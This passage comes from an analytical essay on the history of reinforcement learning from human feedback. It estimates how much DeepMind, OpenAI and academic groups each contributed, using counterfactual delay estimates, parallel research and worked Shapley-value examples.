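The plan didn't depend on DeepMind either. Christiano had been writing about the approach since 2015, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had already outlined similar experiments. Christiano needed the method for iterated amplification, so he had a reason to continue if the first attempt failed. OpenAI persisted with language after the first prototype disappointed him in mid-2017, and by 2018 Irving was building a larger team to try again.

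DeepMind's labor would have been harder to replace. The project seems to have taken less than six months. If DeepMind's researchers did half the work and nobody at OpenAI could take it over, the other three authors would have needed up to six months more. If they did less, or if OpenAI had moved one or two of its roughly 50 other employees onto the project, the delay might have been a few weeks.

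At the start, Leike thought the team was more likely to fail than to get good results in time. A smaller team could therefore have missed its deadline or finished with results on fewer Atari games. Hiring wouldn't have fixed this quickly. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that technical AI safety lacked people much more than money, and that he had to stop himself from trying to do everything that needed doing.

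DeepMind's 2018 agenda would probably still have appeared. Leike was already interested in how machines could learn objectives, and he could have read OpenAI's paper. But he would have known less about how such systems fail in practice, and the second joint Atari paper might have come later or covered less.

A delay to the 2017 paper would not necessarily have delayed OpenAI's language work, which also depended on things that weren't ready. The first results with language models came more than a year later than Christiano had hoped, after OpenAI had built GPT-2 and the software the team needed. If the 2017 paper had come out in December instead of June, Irving could still have started his team in 2018, and the 2019 paper might have appeared on the same date or a month or two later.

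### If DeepMind had had no safety team

In this case, the 2018 agenda and most of DeepMind's experiments on how learned rewards fail would also be missing. OpenAI already had ideas similar to the agenda's main one, in Christiano's scheme of March 2017 and in debate. It didn't have a single text that collected the known problems with learned rewards and matched them with remedies. Somebody might have written one a year or two later, but that wasn't certain.

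The experiments would have been easier to replace. OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries repeated one of the main findings, that training too hard against a fixed reward model makes the real results worse. Without DeepMind, that finding would have come about two years later.

The reward modeling agenda mainly influenced the stated aims of the later papers. Lambert and colleagues write that the branch of RLHF concerned with language models originated with it, but the agenda came out in November 2018, more than a year after Christiano and Radford had tried the method on a language model.

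Leike's path without DeepMind is much less certain. DeepMind was only starting to build its technical safety team when he applied, and all three founders interviewed him, as he told Wiblin and Harris. Without that job, he might have stayed in theoretical research, or he might equally have joined OpenAI's tiny safety team. If he had joined OpenAI, it would have had his help about four years sooner and could have made more progress than it did.

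If Leike hadn't gone to either lab, OpenAI would have lost more than his work on the 2017 paper. He took over Christiano's team in 2021 and helped lead InstructGPT. In July 2023 Filan introduced him as co-leader of OpenAI's new superalignment team, which was meant to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Somebody else would have filled those jobs, and Lowe was already working on what became InstructGPT. But few people had spent four years on reward modeling. Without Leike, InstructGPT could have come out several months later, or with no delay at all.

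DeepMind's safety team may also have made AGI safety more respectable. Legg told Patel that DeepMind was, he guessed, the first AGI company and had always had a safety group. He said this gave the field some credibility when AGI was still a fringe term. "Always" is an overstatement, since the first safety hire came around 2013 and worked on safety only part-time. Still, some machine learning researchers probably took safety more seriously because DeepMind did. Amodei didn't need the team to interest him in it, since Legg had known him since about 2005 and the two had talked about AGI safety on and off.

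### If DeepMind had never existed

Some of the 2017 paper's results could have been produced without DeepMind's earlier research. The robot experiments used an algorithm, TRPO, and a simulator that both came from outside DeepMind. The Atari experiments would have been much harder to do, because they relied heavily on DeepMind's earlier research.

Other people would eventually have combined neural networks with reinforcement learning. Legg pointed out to Patel that DeepMind had nothing to do with ImageNet, the collection of labeled pictures on which neural networks made their breakthrough in 2012, and that ImageNet did a lot to attract investment. He credited DeepMind with AlphaGo, which he said had changed some people's minds, and with projects too big for most university groups.

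Without DeepMind, OpenAI might not have existed. In May 2015, the year after Google bought DeepMind, Altman wrote to Musk that if somebody was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, was worried about that lab in particular, and in a 2016 email he said it was causing him extreme mental stress. Both emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

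Fear of DeepMind was part of the reason for founding and funding OpenAI, but it can't have been the whole reason. Altman's email was about Google, which would still have had Google Brain without DeepMind, and OpenAI's founders had other motives for wanting their own lab. But if OpenAI had started two years later, or with less money, everything that followed there would have changed. Christiano could have pursued his plan at a university, or at Google, where Amodei had worked, but it's unclear who would have built GPT-2.

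In a world without DeepMind's work on deep reinforcement learning, it makes little sense to ask what OpenAI would have done alone. That scenario matters for judging DeepMind's total influence on AI, but it is a poor way to judge its part in RLHF, because every use of deep reinforcement learning would then count as a contribution to learning from human preferences.

### Was somebody bound to do it?

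Christiano thought so, writing in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF was "definitely going to be done sooner or later." His team had worked on it before it had much commercial value, and he expected that others would have done it once it did. He thought that if the world had ended up without RLHF, the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well, not that nobody had tried it.

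Christiano's example was John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after seeing how well GPT-3 did. Christiano thought Schulman would have done so even without any earlier work on RLHF. Since the two had similar tastes in research, he expected Schulman would then have built RLHF or something equally good.

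Habryka was unimpressed. He replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety and would probably have left RLHF alone if Christiano had argued forcefully that it removed an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted that, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Habryka said he would be more persuaded by RLHF teams at organizations that had no connection with Christiano or his opinions. He couldn't think of any, since he didn't count Anthropic.

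He overlooked DeepMind, which had published GopherCite and Sparrow the year before. But DeepMind wouldn't have passed his test, because it had helped write the 2017 paper and had later hired Irving. Google's chatbot LaMDA is better evidence for his side. According to another commenter, Google trained the early 2022 version without RLHF, even though it had the money and the models and could read OpenAI's papers.

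Habryka's objection is a good one against the claim that the wider industry would soon have come up with RLHF, but it is much weaker against the claim that OpenAI could have managed without DeepMind. Schulman, Christiano, Amodei and Irving all worked at OpenAI. If they influenced one another, that is a reason to doubt that they count as separate inventors, but also a reason to expect that one of them would have got the method working there.

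However, "sooner or later" doesn't specify how much later. Schulman turned to language models after GPT-3, which came out in 2020. If OpenAI had waited for him, its first RLHF results on language might have arrived in 2021 instead of 2019, and the InstructGPT team would have had no earlier projects to learn from. The method might also have looked different by then. Christiano noted that with good enough models, developers might ask the AI to predict what people would prefer, without collecting new human data.

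He attributed the dispute to a lasting disagreement about technology, in which he gives more weight to fundamentals and Habryka gives more to chance. Other researchers' work at the time gives some idea of who was right about RLHF.

### Who else was close?

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in the early 1960s that two or more scientists usually make the same discovery independently. He suggested that many discoveries seem to have a single author only because rivals dropped their own work when they saw the result in print. Legg made much the same point from experience when he told Patel that good ideas are often "in the air."

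If Merton is right, the lack of an exact equivalent of the 2017 paper proves little, because after June 2017 nobody had much reason to publish one. But that argument can explain away any lack of evidence. The work that other groups did publish is a better test, provided they didn't get the idea from OpenAI and DeepMind.

Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, presented one such project in July 2017. People compared pairs of short simulated drives, and the system learned how they wanted a car to behave, choosing each pair to learn as much as possible from the answer. Conference papers are due months in advance, so the group almost certainly worked independently. But their reward was a weighted sum of a few hand-picked features, which makes it closer to Akrour's robot experiments than to a network that learns from images.

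Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) had a similar idea in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*. They called machine translation a natural candidate for reinforcement learning from human feedback, since a bilingual person can rate a translation much faster than write one. Facebook was already asking users to rate its translations from one to five stars. The paper came out in July 2017, too soon after the OpenAI and DeepMind paper for its experiments to have been a response. The approach grew out of 2015 work on learning from a single score per output.

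However, Nguyen and colleagues trained their system on simulated ratings, not ratings from people. They took an automatic measure of translation quality and distorted it to resemble human ratings. They rounded it to a few grades, made it too harsh or too generous, and added as much random variation as they found in real ratings of 7,200 sentences. The translation system still improved. They also didn't train a reward model, so every translation the system practiced on needed its own rating. Collecting those ratings from people would have taken far more work than the 2017 method requires.

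The most similar work in games was *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues), which came out in September 2017. It added a deep neural network to the 2009 TAMER system, and Peter Stone worked on both. A person watched an agent play the Atari game Bowling and scored its behavior as it played. The network learned to predict those scores, on the assumption that each one referred to something the agent had done between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. The part of the network that processes images had already learned to compress and reconstruct game screens, so the person didn't have to spend time teaching it to process images.

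After 15 minutes of feedback, the agent played Bowling better than people, often including its own trainer. Several ordinary deep reinforcement learning methods had reached only 35 to 70 points out of 270 after days of training. Warnell and colleagues cite the 2017 paper as similar work, but say their method needs a few thousand steps of play instead of about 10 million and runs on a laptop. They knew of the paper by the time they wrote theirs, but they probably started independently, because adding a deep network was the natural next step for TAMER and three months is not long to do it in.

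However, like the original TAMER, the agent maximized only immediate approval, so it couldn't have found a long sequence of moves that its trainer didn't already recognize as good.

The strongest evidence that these results were inevitable comes from machine translation. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) collected human judgments of 800 machine translations, trained a reward model to predict them, and used its predictions to train a translation system with reinforcement learning. The system gained more than one point on BLEU, a standard 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. This work came 16 months before OpenAI published its first results from training GPT-2 on human preferences.

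Kreutzer and colleagues did this for their own reasons. Their group in Heidelberg had worked for years on simulated feedback and wanted to know whether the results held with feedback from real people. An earlier attempt using 148,000 star ratings from users of an online shopping site had failed, and the researchers suspected that the ratings were unreliable. This time they recruited university students fluent in German and English. Some rated translations on a five-point scale and others chose between two translations.

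People who gave ratings agreed with each other about as much as people who made choices did (0.23 and 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement). Correcting for strict and lenient raters raised agreement on the ratings to 0.28. A reward model trained on the corrected ratings also did better than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the choices. So if this research team had been first to popularize learning from human feedback, developers might have spent the next few years collecting ratings instead of comparisons.

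Kreutzer and colleagues cite the 2017 paper and TAMER as earlier systems that learned a reward from people. Their project's aim was clearly their own, but the 2017 paper may have influenced their decision to use a reward model. They also trained on a fixed set of judgments rather than collecting more as the system improved. Training this way led to endless Pong rallies in the 2017 team's work.

The papers from 2019 are weaker evidence. Florian Böhm and colleagues learned a reward from rated summaries, and Natasha Jaques and colleagues trained chatbots on signs that users were enjoying a conversation. Both teams published two years after OpenAI and DeepMind's 2017 paper, so they had plenty of time to learn from it. Their work shows that researchers elsewhere could apply learned human preferences to language without copying Ziegler's team, but not what would have happened if the 2017 paper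 had never appeared.

By the end of 2017, other groups had most of the components. Sadigh had used comparisons, Warnell had trained a deep network to learn approval from raw images, and Nguyen had applied reinforcement learning to text. Nobody outside OpenAI and DeepMind had published all the components together at the scale of the 2017 experiments. Combining them might have taken another group one or two years. Christiano has the stronger case on whether the idea would have arrived, but Habryka has a point about speed, because none of these groups had a large language model or a plan to build a general assistant.

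This parallel work is weak evidence of what would have happened without DeepMind, because DeepMind influenced it too. Nguyen's system used A2C, and Warnell's borrowed from the research that followed DeepMind's success on Atari. Kreutzer and colleagues open their paper with DeepMind's results in Atari and Go, which they say had renewed interest in reinforcement learning for language.

### Could DeepMind have done it alone?

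DeepMind had a good chance of producing something like the 2017 paper by itself. It had the Atari agents, experienced engineers, and a researcher, Leike, who was already asking how to learn an objective. In 2018 its staff appear to have done most of the work on the second joint paper. But Leike had only recently moved from theory to experiments, and he described the 2017 project to Wiblin and Harris as a small step in a direction that few people had explored. Christiano had been thinking about that direction for two years and had specific plans for what to do next. Without him and Amodei, DeepMind might have needed another six to eighteen months.

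Without OpenAI, DeepMind would have fallen far behind on language models, so it depended on OpenAI far more than the reverse. When DeepMind announced the 2017 results, the next steps it mentioned included reducing the amount of feedback and letting people give it in ordinary language, but not training a language model on human preferences. It published GopherCite two and a half years after OpenAI's first paper on the subject, even though it had OpenAI's papers to follow and Irving on the team. DeepMind would also have lacked the example of GPT-3 if OpenAI hadn't existed, and GPT-3 gave every other lab a reason to build large language models.

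### How long would the delays have been?

The ranges below are judgments based on how long the real projects took, how close other groups were, and what was holding up the next step. A reasonable person could double or halve most of them.

| What is missing | Delay to the 2017 paper | Delay to the ideas in the 2018 agenda | Delay to RLHF for language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's three researchers, from the 2017 project only | 1 to 6 months | Little or none | 0 to 3 months |
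| DeepMind's safety team | 1 to 6 months | None for using AI to help people judge AI; 1 to 2 years for the collected problems and remedies, if anyone wrote them up | 0 to 6 months |
| DeepMind as a whole | 1 to 3 years | 1 to 3 years | 1 to 4 years |
| OpenAI as a whole | 6 to 18 months | Up to a year | 3 to 5 years |

The figures for a world without DeepMind are the least reliable, because they depend mostly on whether somebody would still have founded OpenAI. If so, the low end of each range is more likely. TRPO shows that people outside DeepMind could build good deep reinforcement learning methods by 2015, and the language work depended much more on GPT-2 than on the Atari work.

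Delays also tend to shrink with time. Christiano told Patel that if AI development slowed by a year, researchers would probably make up half or two-thirds of the lost time later, because they would get through the easy improvements faster. The same should be true of RLHF. The method took little compute compared with training GPT-3, so once OpenAI had a large model and customers who wanted it to follow instructions, a late start wouldn't have held it back for long.

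The public might have noticed even less difference. Christiano thought GPT-4 might well have attracted as much attention as ChatGPT did, and it came out less than four months later.

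## How does credit divide under different rules?

If OpenAI would have produced much the same results without DeepMind, DeepMind's counterfactual credit is small. OpenAI doesn't automatically get the rest, because, as with the two people and the piano, each lab gets no credit if either could have done the work alone and full credit if the work needed both.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, uses calculus to show how counterfactual credit can total zero. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at roughly the same time, so the world would still have had it without one of them, and neither gets any credit. The total can also be too high. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), a blog post defending counterfactual credit, describes a debater who wins by two votes to one. The debater and both judges in the majority were necessary for the win, so one victory produces three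 full credits. The post accepts this total on the grounds that each of the three made the whole difference.

That is a fair answer to the question of what difference one contributor made, but it doesn't help divide credit for a joint product between two labs, because their shares must add up to 100 percent.

### The Shapley share

Shapley shares, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out in the early 1950s, do add up to the total credit. Each contributor's share is the average of what they add across every order in which the contributors could join. If moving a piano takes two people, whoever joins second adds everything. Each person joins second in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit.

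For any number of contributors, the share of contributor i is:

φ(i) = Σ [s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of contributors, S is a group that doesn't include i, s is the number of members in it, and v is the value a group could achieve. The sum covers every possible S, including the empty group. The first bracket is the chance that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order (4! means 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1). The second is what i adds to the group.

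The Shapley share is the only rule with all four of these properties:

- The shares add up to the total value.
- Two contributors who would add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- A contributor who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- If the work consists of separate pieces, a contributor's share of the whole is the sum of their shares of the pieces.

The third property doesn't follow from the other three, although Sempere writes that it does. An equal split among all participants has the other three properties, but it gives credit to a participant who contributed nothing.

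### A two-lab example

Let 1 be the value of everything the two labs achieved in learning from human preferences. Suppose OpenAI alone would have achieved 0.8 of it and DeepMind alone 0.3. These numbers are illustrative and nobody has measured them, but they roughly fit a history in which OpenAI could have done most of the work by itself a little later, while DeepMind would have fallen far behind on language models.

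Without DeepMind, the value drops from 1 to 0.8, so DeepMind's counterfactual credit is 0.2. Without OpenAI, it drops to 0.3, so OpenAI's is 0.7. The two credits add up to 0.9. Either lab could have supplied the remaining 0.1, so neither gets counterfactual credit for it.

The Shapley calculation averages what each lab adds over the two possible orders of joining. If OpenAI joins first, it adds 0.8 and DeepMind adds 0.2. If DeepMind joins first, it adds 0.3 and OpenAI adds 0.7. OpenAI's average is therefore 0.75 and DeepMind's is 0.25. In effect, the rule evenly splits the 0.1 that either lab could have supplied.

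DeepMind's share depends heavily on the inputs:

| OpenAI alone | DeepMind alone | DeepMind's counterfactual credit | DeepMind's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.175 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

DeepMind's share falls by 0.05 for every 0.1 added to what OpenAI could have done alone, and rises by 0.05 for every 0.1 added to what DeepMind could have done alone. DeepMind's counterfactual credit depends only on how well OpenAI would have managed without it. If a delay of a few months would have done OpenAI little harm, 0.8 is too low a value for what OpenAI could have done alone, and the second row is closer to the truth.

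A single share for the whole project can also hide differences between its parts. Suppose the 2017 paper accounts for 0.4 of the value, of which OpenAI alone would have achieved 0.3 and DeepMind alone 0.25. The later work accounts for the other 0.6, of which OpenAI alone would have achieved 0.5 and DeepMind alone 0.05. The totals and DeepMind's overall share are the same as before, but that share now consists of 0.175 for the paper, or about 44 percent of the paper's value, and 0.075 for the later work, or 12.5 percent of its value.

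### Adding academia

University groups had much of the basic idea before 2017 and were working on similar systems at the time, so they could count as a third contributor. Suppose that OpenAI alone would have achieved 0.7, DeepMind 0.3 and academia 0.2. OpenAI's figure is lower than before because it now has to manage without academic work. The two labs together would have reached 0.9, OpenAI with academia 0.8, DeepMind with academia 0.5, and all three 1. The three can join in six orders:

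| Order of joining | OpenAI adds | DeepMind adds | Academia adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, DeepMind, academia | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| OpenAI, academia, DeepMind | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| DeepMind, OpenAI, academia | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| DeepMind, academia, OpenAI | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Academia, OpenAI, DeepMind | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Academia, DeepMind, OpenAI | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **Average** | **0.60** | **0.25** | **0.15** |

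The counterfactual credits here are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which leaves a fifth of the value with nobody.

DeepMind's share happens to be 0.25 again, so in this example academia's credit comes entirely out of OpenAI's share. But if OpenAI and academia could have reached 0.95 without DeepMind, DeepMind's share would fall to 0.20.

Somebody could also argue that academic papers count as background, like the laws of physics, because they were free for anyone to use. The labs would then divide only the 0.8 they added to academia's 0.2. DeepMind would still get 0.25, which is 31 percent of that 0.8.

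### The case for sharing

Sempere also argues that people who try to maximize their own counterfactual credit can end up doing less good. In his example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. One charity needs $2,000 and would produce 15 units of good, while two others need $1,000 each and would produce 10 units apiece. If Alice and Bob jointly fund the expensive charity, each gets counterfactual credit for all 15 units. If they each fund a cheaper one, each gets credit for only 10, although the total is 20. Each person's Shapley share is 7.5 for the expensive charity and 10 for a cheaper one, so maximizing Shapley credit would lead them to fund the two cheaper charities and do more good.

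The rule also removes the advantage of going last. Suppose a government builds clinics that few people visit, and then a charity sends out reminders that bring people in. Both were necessary for the extra vaccinations, so their Shapley shares would be the same if the charity had been ready with its reminders before the clinics existed, even though whichever acted last may seem to deserve all the credit. For RLHF, this means that OpenAI doesn't earn extra credit just because it took the last step, from a published method to ChatGPT.

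The same rules apply to harm. Sempere imagines ten people who each replicate OpenAI's GPT-2 and release it, when a single release would have done all the damage. Counterfactually, none of them did any harm, because the other nine would have released it anyway. Their Shapley shares are a tenth of the damage each. In *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit reached a similar judgment without calculating shares. He argued that if two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither made a difference, but both acted wrongly because together they killed him.

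That weakens one defense of RLHF research. Researchers who helped start a race can't escape all responsibility just because others helped start it at the same time. It's less clear whether they can if the others only would have done so, since everyone acted in both of these examples.

### What Shapley shares get wrong

Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, treat the Shapley value as the right concept for work that produces value only when enough people contribute. They doubt that anyone can calculate it in most cases, because it requires knowing what groups that never existed would have produced. The calculation takes three numbers for two labs, seven for three contributors, and 63 for the 2017 paper's six authors. Only the value that everybody achieved together is known from history. The other numbers are guesses, and a result like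 0.25 looks much more exact than they are.

The shares also change with how you count contributors, even though the work is the same. Suppose the 2017 paper needed all six authors. If each person counts separately, DeepMind's three researchers get a sixth each, or half in total. If OpenAI counts as one contributor and DeepMind's researchers as three, DeepMind gets three quarters. If DeepMind counts as one and OpenAI's researchers as three, DeepMind gets one quarter.

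Sempere finds the same effect in his vaccination example. With a single government, a charity whose reminders lead to 500,000 extra vaccinations gets credit for 250,000. If the government consists of ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's credit drops to about 45,000. Comparing OpenAI and DeepMind fairly requires counting both as labs or both as collections of people.

It is also hard to decide what counts as a contributor. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* compares paying a person to deliver lifesaving medicine with paying a robot to do it. If only people share credit, the donor gets twice as much for using the robot, though the patient benefits equally either way. The post criticizes a cruder rule that divides the total evenly, but Shapley shares have the same weakness.

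More strangely, contributors can earn credit for things they never did. In one of Sempere's examples, an organization has a job worth 100 units of good and three equally qualified applicants with nothing else to do. The organization gets 75 units of credit and each applicant gets 8.33, including the two it turns away. In the two-lab example, 0.15 of DeepMind's 0.25 comes from the order in which it joins first, so that part is credit for what DeepMind would have done if OpenAI hadn't been there. Authorship credit avoids this because it counts only work that somebody did, but it doesn't distinguish necessary work from work that made no difference.

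### Deciding what to do next

The most serious objection is that a fair way to divide past credit can be a bad guide to action. Parfit imagines a hundred miners trapped in a flooding shaft. Four people standing on a platform can raise the lift and save them all, and four are ready to do it. A fifth person could join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. The fifth person should save the ten, who will otherwise die, because the miners will survive either way. But dividing credit equally favors joining, since a one-fifth share of the rescue is equal to 20 lives.

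Parfit meant this as an objection to the view that each person does an equal share of the good. Shapley values also give equal shares here, because the five rescuers are interchangeable. In another of his cases, saving 100 people takes all four of the rescuers available, and one of them could save 50 others instead. If that person leaves, 50 people are saved and 100 die, yet the equal-share view favors leaving because it credits each of the four with only 25 lives.

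A research lab can make the same mistake. Suppose DeepMind's researchers are choosing between the joint project and another project worth 0.22, and OpenAI will go ahead in any case. If they go by Shapley share, they will join, because their share of the joint project is 0.25. But joining adds only 0.2, so the world would be better off if they did the other project, with a total of 1.02 instead of 1.

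Defenders of Shapley shares can reply that this treats OpenAI's decision as open when it isn't. If OpenAI has already committed, its work should be taken as given, and only DeepMind still has a decision to make. With a single contributor, the Shapley share equals the counterfactual credit, as Sempere himself points out, so the reply works by returning to counterfactual credit.

It is harder to say what people should do when nobody has committed. Sempere describes twenty people who can each do 10 units of good alone, or can all join a project that needs every one of them and produces 100. Each would get counterfactual credit for the full 100 by joining, so they might all join and produce 100 units instead of the 200 they could produce separately. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* resolves a smaller version of this puzzle by considering what the others would actually do.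 If one person's refusal would lead the others to work alone, then refusing results in 200 units, and careful counterfactual reasoning leads to the right choice.

But if nineteen people will stay with the joint project whatever happens, the twentieth should stay too. Each of the twenty could be right to stay, given what the others are doing, while the group does only half the good it could. *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* covers such cases by considering what a group could have done together as well as what each member could have done. Shapley shares are one way to notice the problem, though the twenty would probably solve it faster by talking to each other.

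Credit also depends on whether it is judged before or after the outcome is known. If two labs work independently on the same problem, each with a 50 percent chance of success, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one succeeds, so each lab adds 25 percentage points. If both succeed, either one would have been enough, but both were still right to try. Someone judging whether DeepMind used its researchers well in 2017 should use the odds at the time, while someone tracing the causes of ChatGPT should use what actually happened.

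Which rule to use depends on the purpose. A commenter on *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* distinguished dividing a fixed amount of credit from deciding how to act. Shapley shares suit the first purpose and counterfactuals suit the second. A funder choosing between safety teams today needs to know what more money would change, and DeepMind's share of credit for a 2017 paper is little help in judging that.

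### Labs or people?

All these calculations treat each lab as a single contributor, but Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, and Irving moved the other way. There are three simple ways to credit their later work on InstructGPT and Sparrow.

| Who gets the credit | Leike's work on InstructGPT | Irving's work on Sparrow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer at the time | OpenAI | DeepMind | Ignores what each man brought with him |
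| The lab where he learned the method | DeepMind | OpenAI | Has no natural stopping point |
| The person | Leike | Irving | Leaves out the models, money and colleagues he relied on |

Research credit usually goes to the employer, which is why Brown's part in the 2017 paper belongs to OpenAI even though the conference version lists him at Google Brain. The employer pays for the work and takes the risk that it will fail. For InstructGPT, OpenAI also supplied GPT-3, the contractors and a project that was already under way. Bylines and footnotes usually show who the employer was, and no work is counted twice. The drawback is that this rule ignores what Leike already knew when he joined OpenAI.

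Crediting the lab that trained Leike corrects that problem but creates bigger ones. By the same reasoning, OpenAI would get part of the credit for Anthropic's early work, and Google would get part of the credit for Amodei's contribution to the 2017 paper, because he had worked there before. DeepMind would have to pass some of its credit for Leike back to Oxford and to the university where he earned his doctorate. DeepMind also benefited from Leike's work while he was there, and already gets credit for the 2017 paper and the reward modeling agenda. Crediting it again for everything he learned from that work would be double counting.

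A Shapley calculation can show how much credit DeepMind might reasonably claim for Leike's work on InstructGPT. The calculation covers only the value he added beyond what the team would have achieved without him, which required both him and OpenAI. If he would have added 80 percent as much without his years at DeepMind, he and OpenAI split that 80 percent equally, and all three split the other 20 percent equally. DeepMind then gets about 7 percent of the value he added, and Leike and OpenAI get about 47 percent each. If he could have added nothing without his DeepMind experience, DeepMind's share would rise to a third, the maximum under this calculation.

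OpenAI can likewise claim some credit for Irving's work at DeepMind. The adjustment in DeepMind's favor is probably larger, because Leike was one of InstructGPT's two team leads, while people other than Irving designed Sparrow and built its reward models. But each adjustment is only a small part of one person's contribution to a team project.

Crediting the person makes the most sense for an employer deciding whom to hire or a committee awarding a prize. Leike's record includes the 2017 paper, the 2018 agenda and InstructGPT, regardless of who employed him. This rule is less useful for comparing institutions, since neither Leike nor Irving could have trained a large language model on his own. For that comparison, the best starting point is to credit the employer at the time, with a small adjustment for what people brought from one lab to the other.
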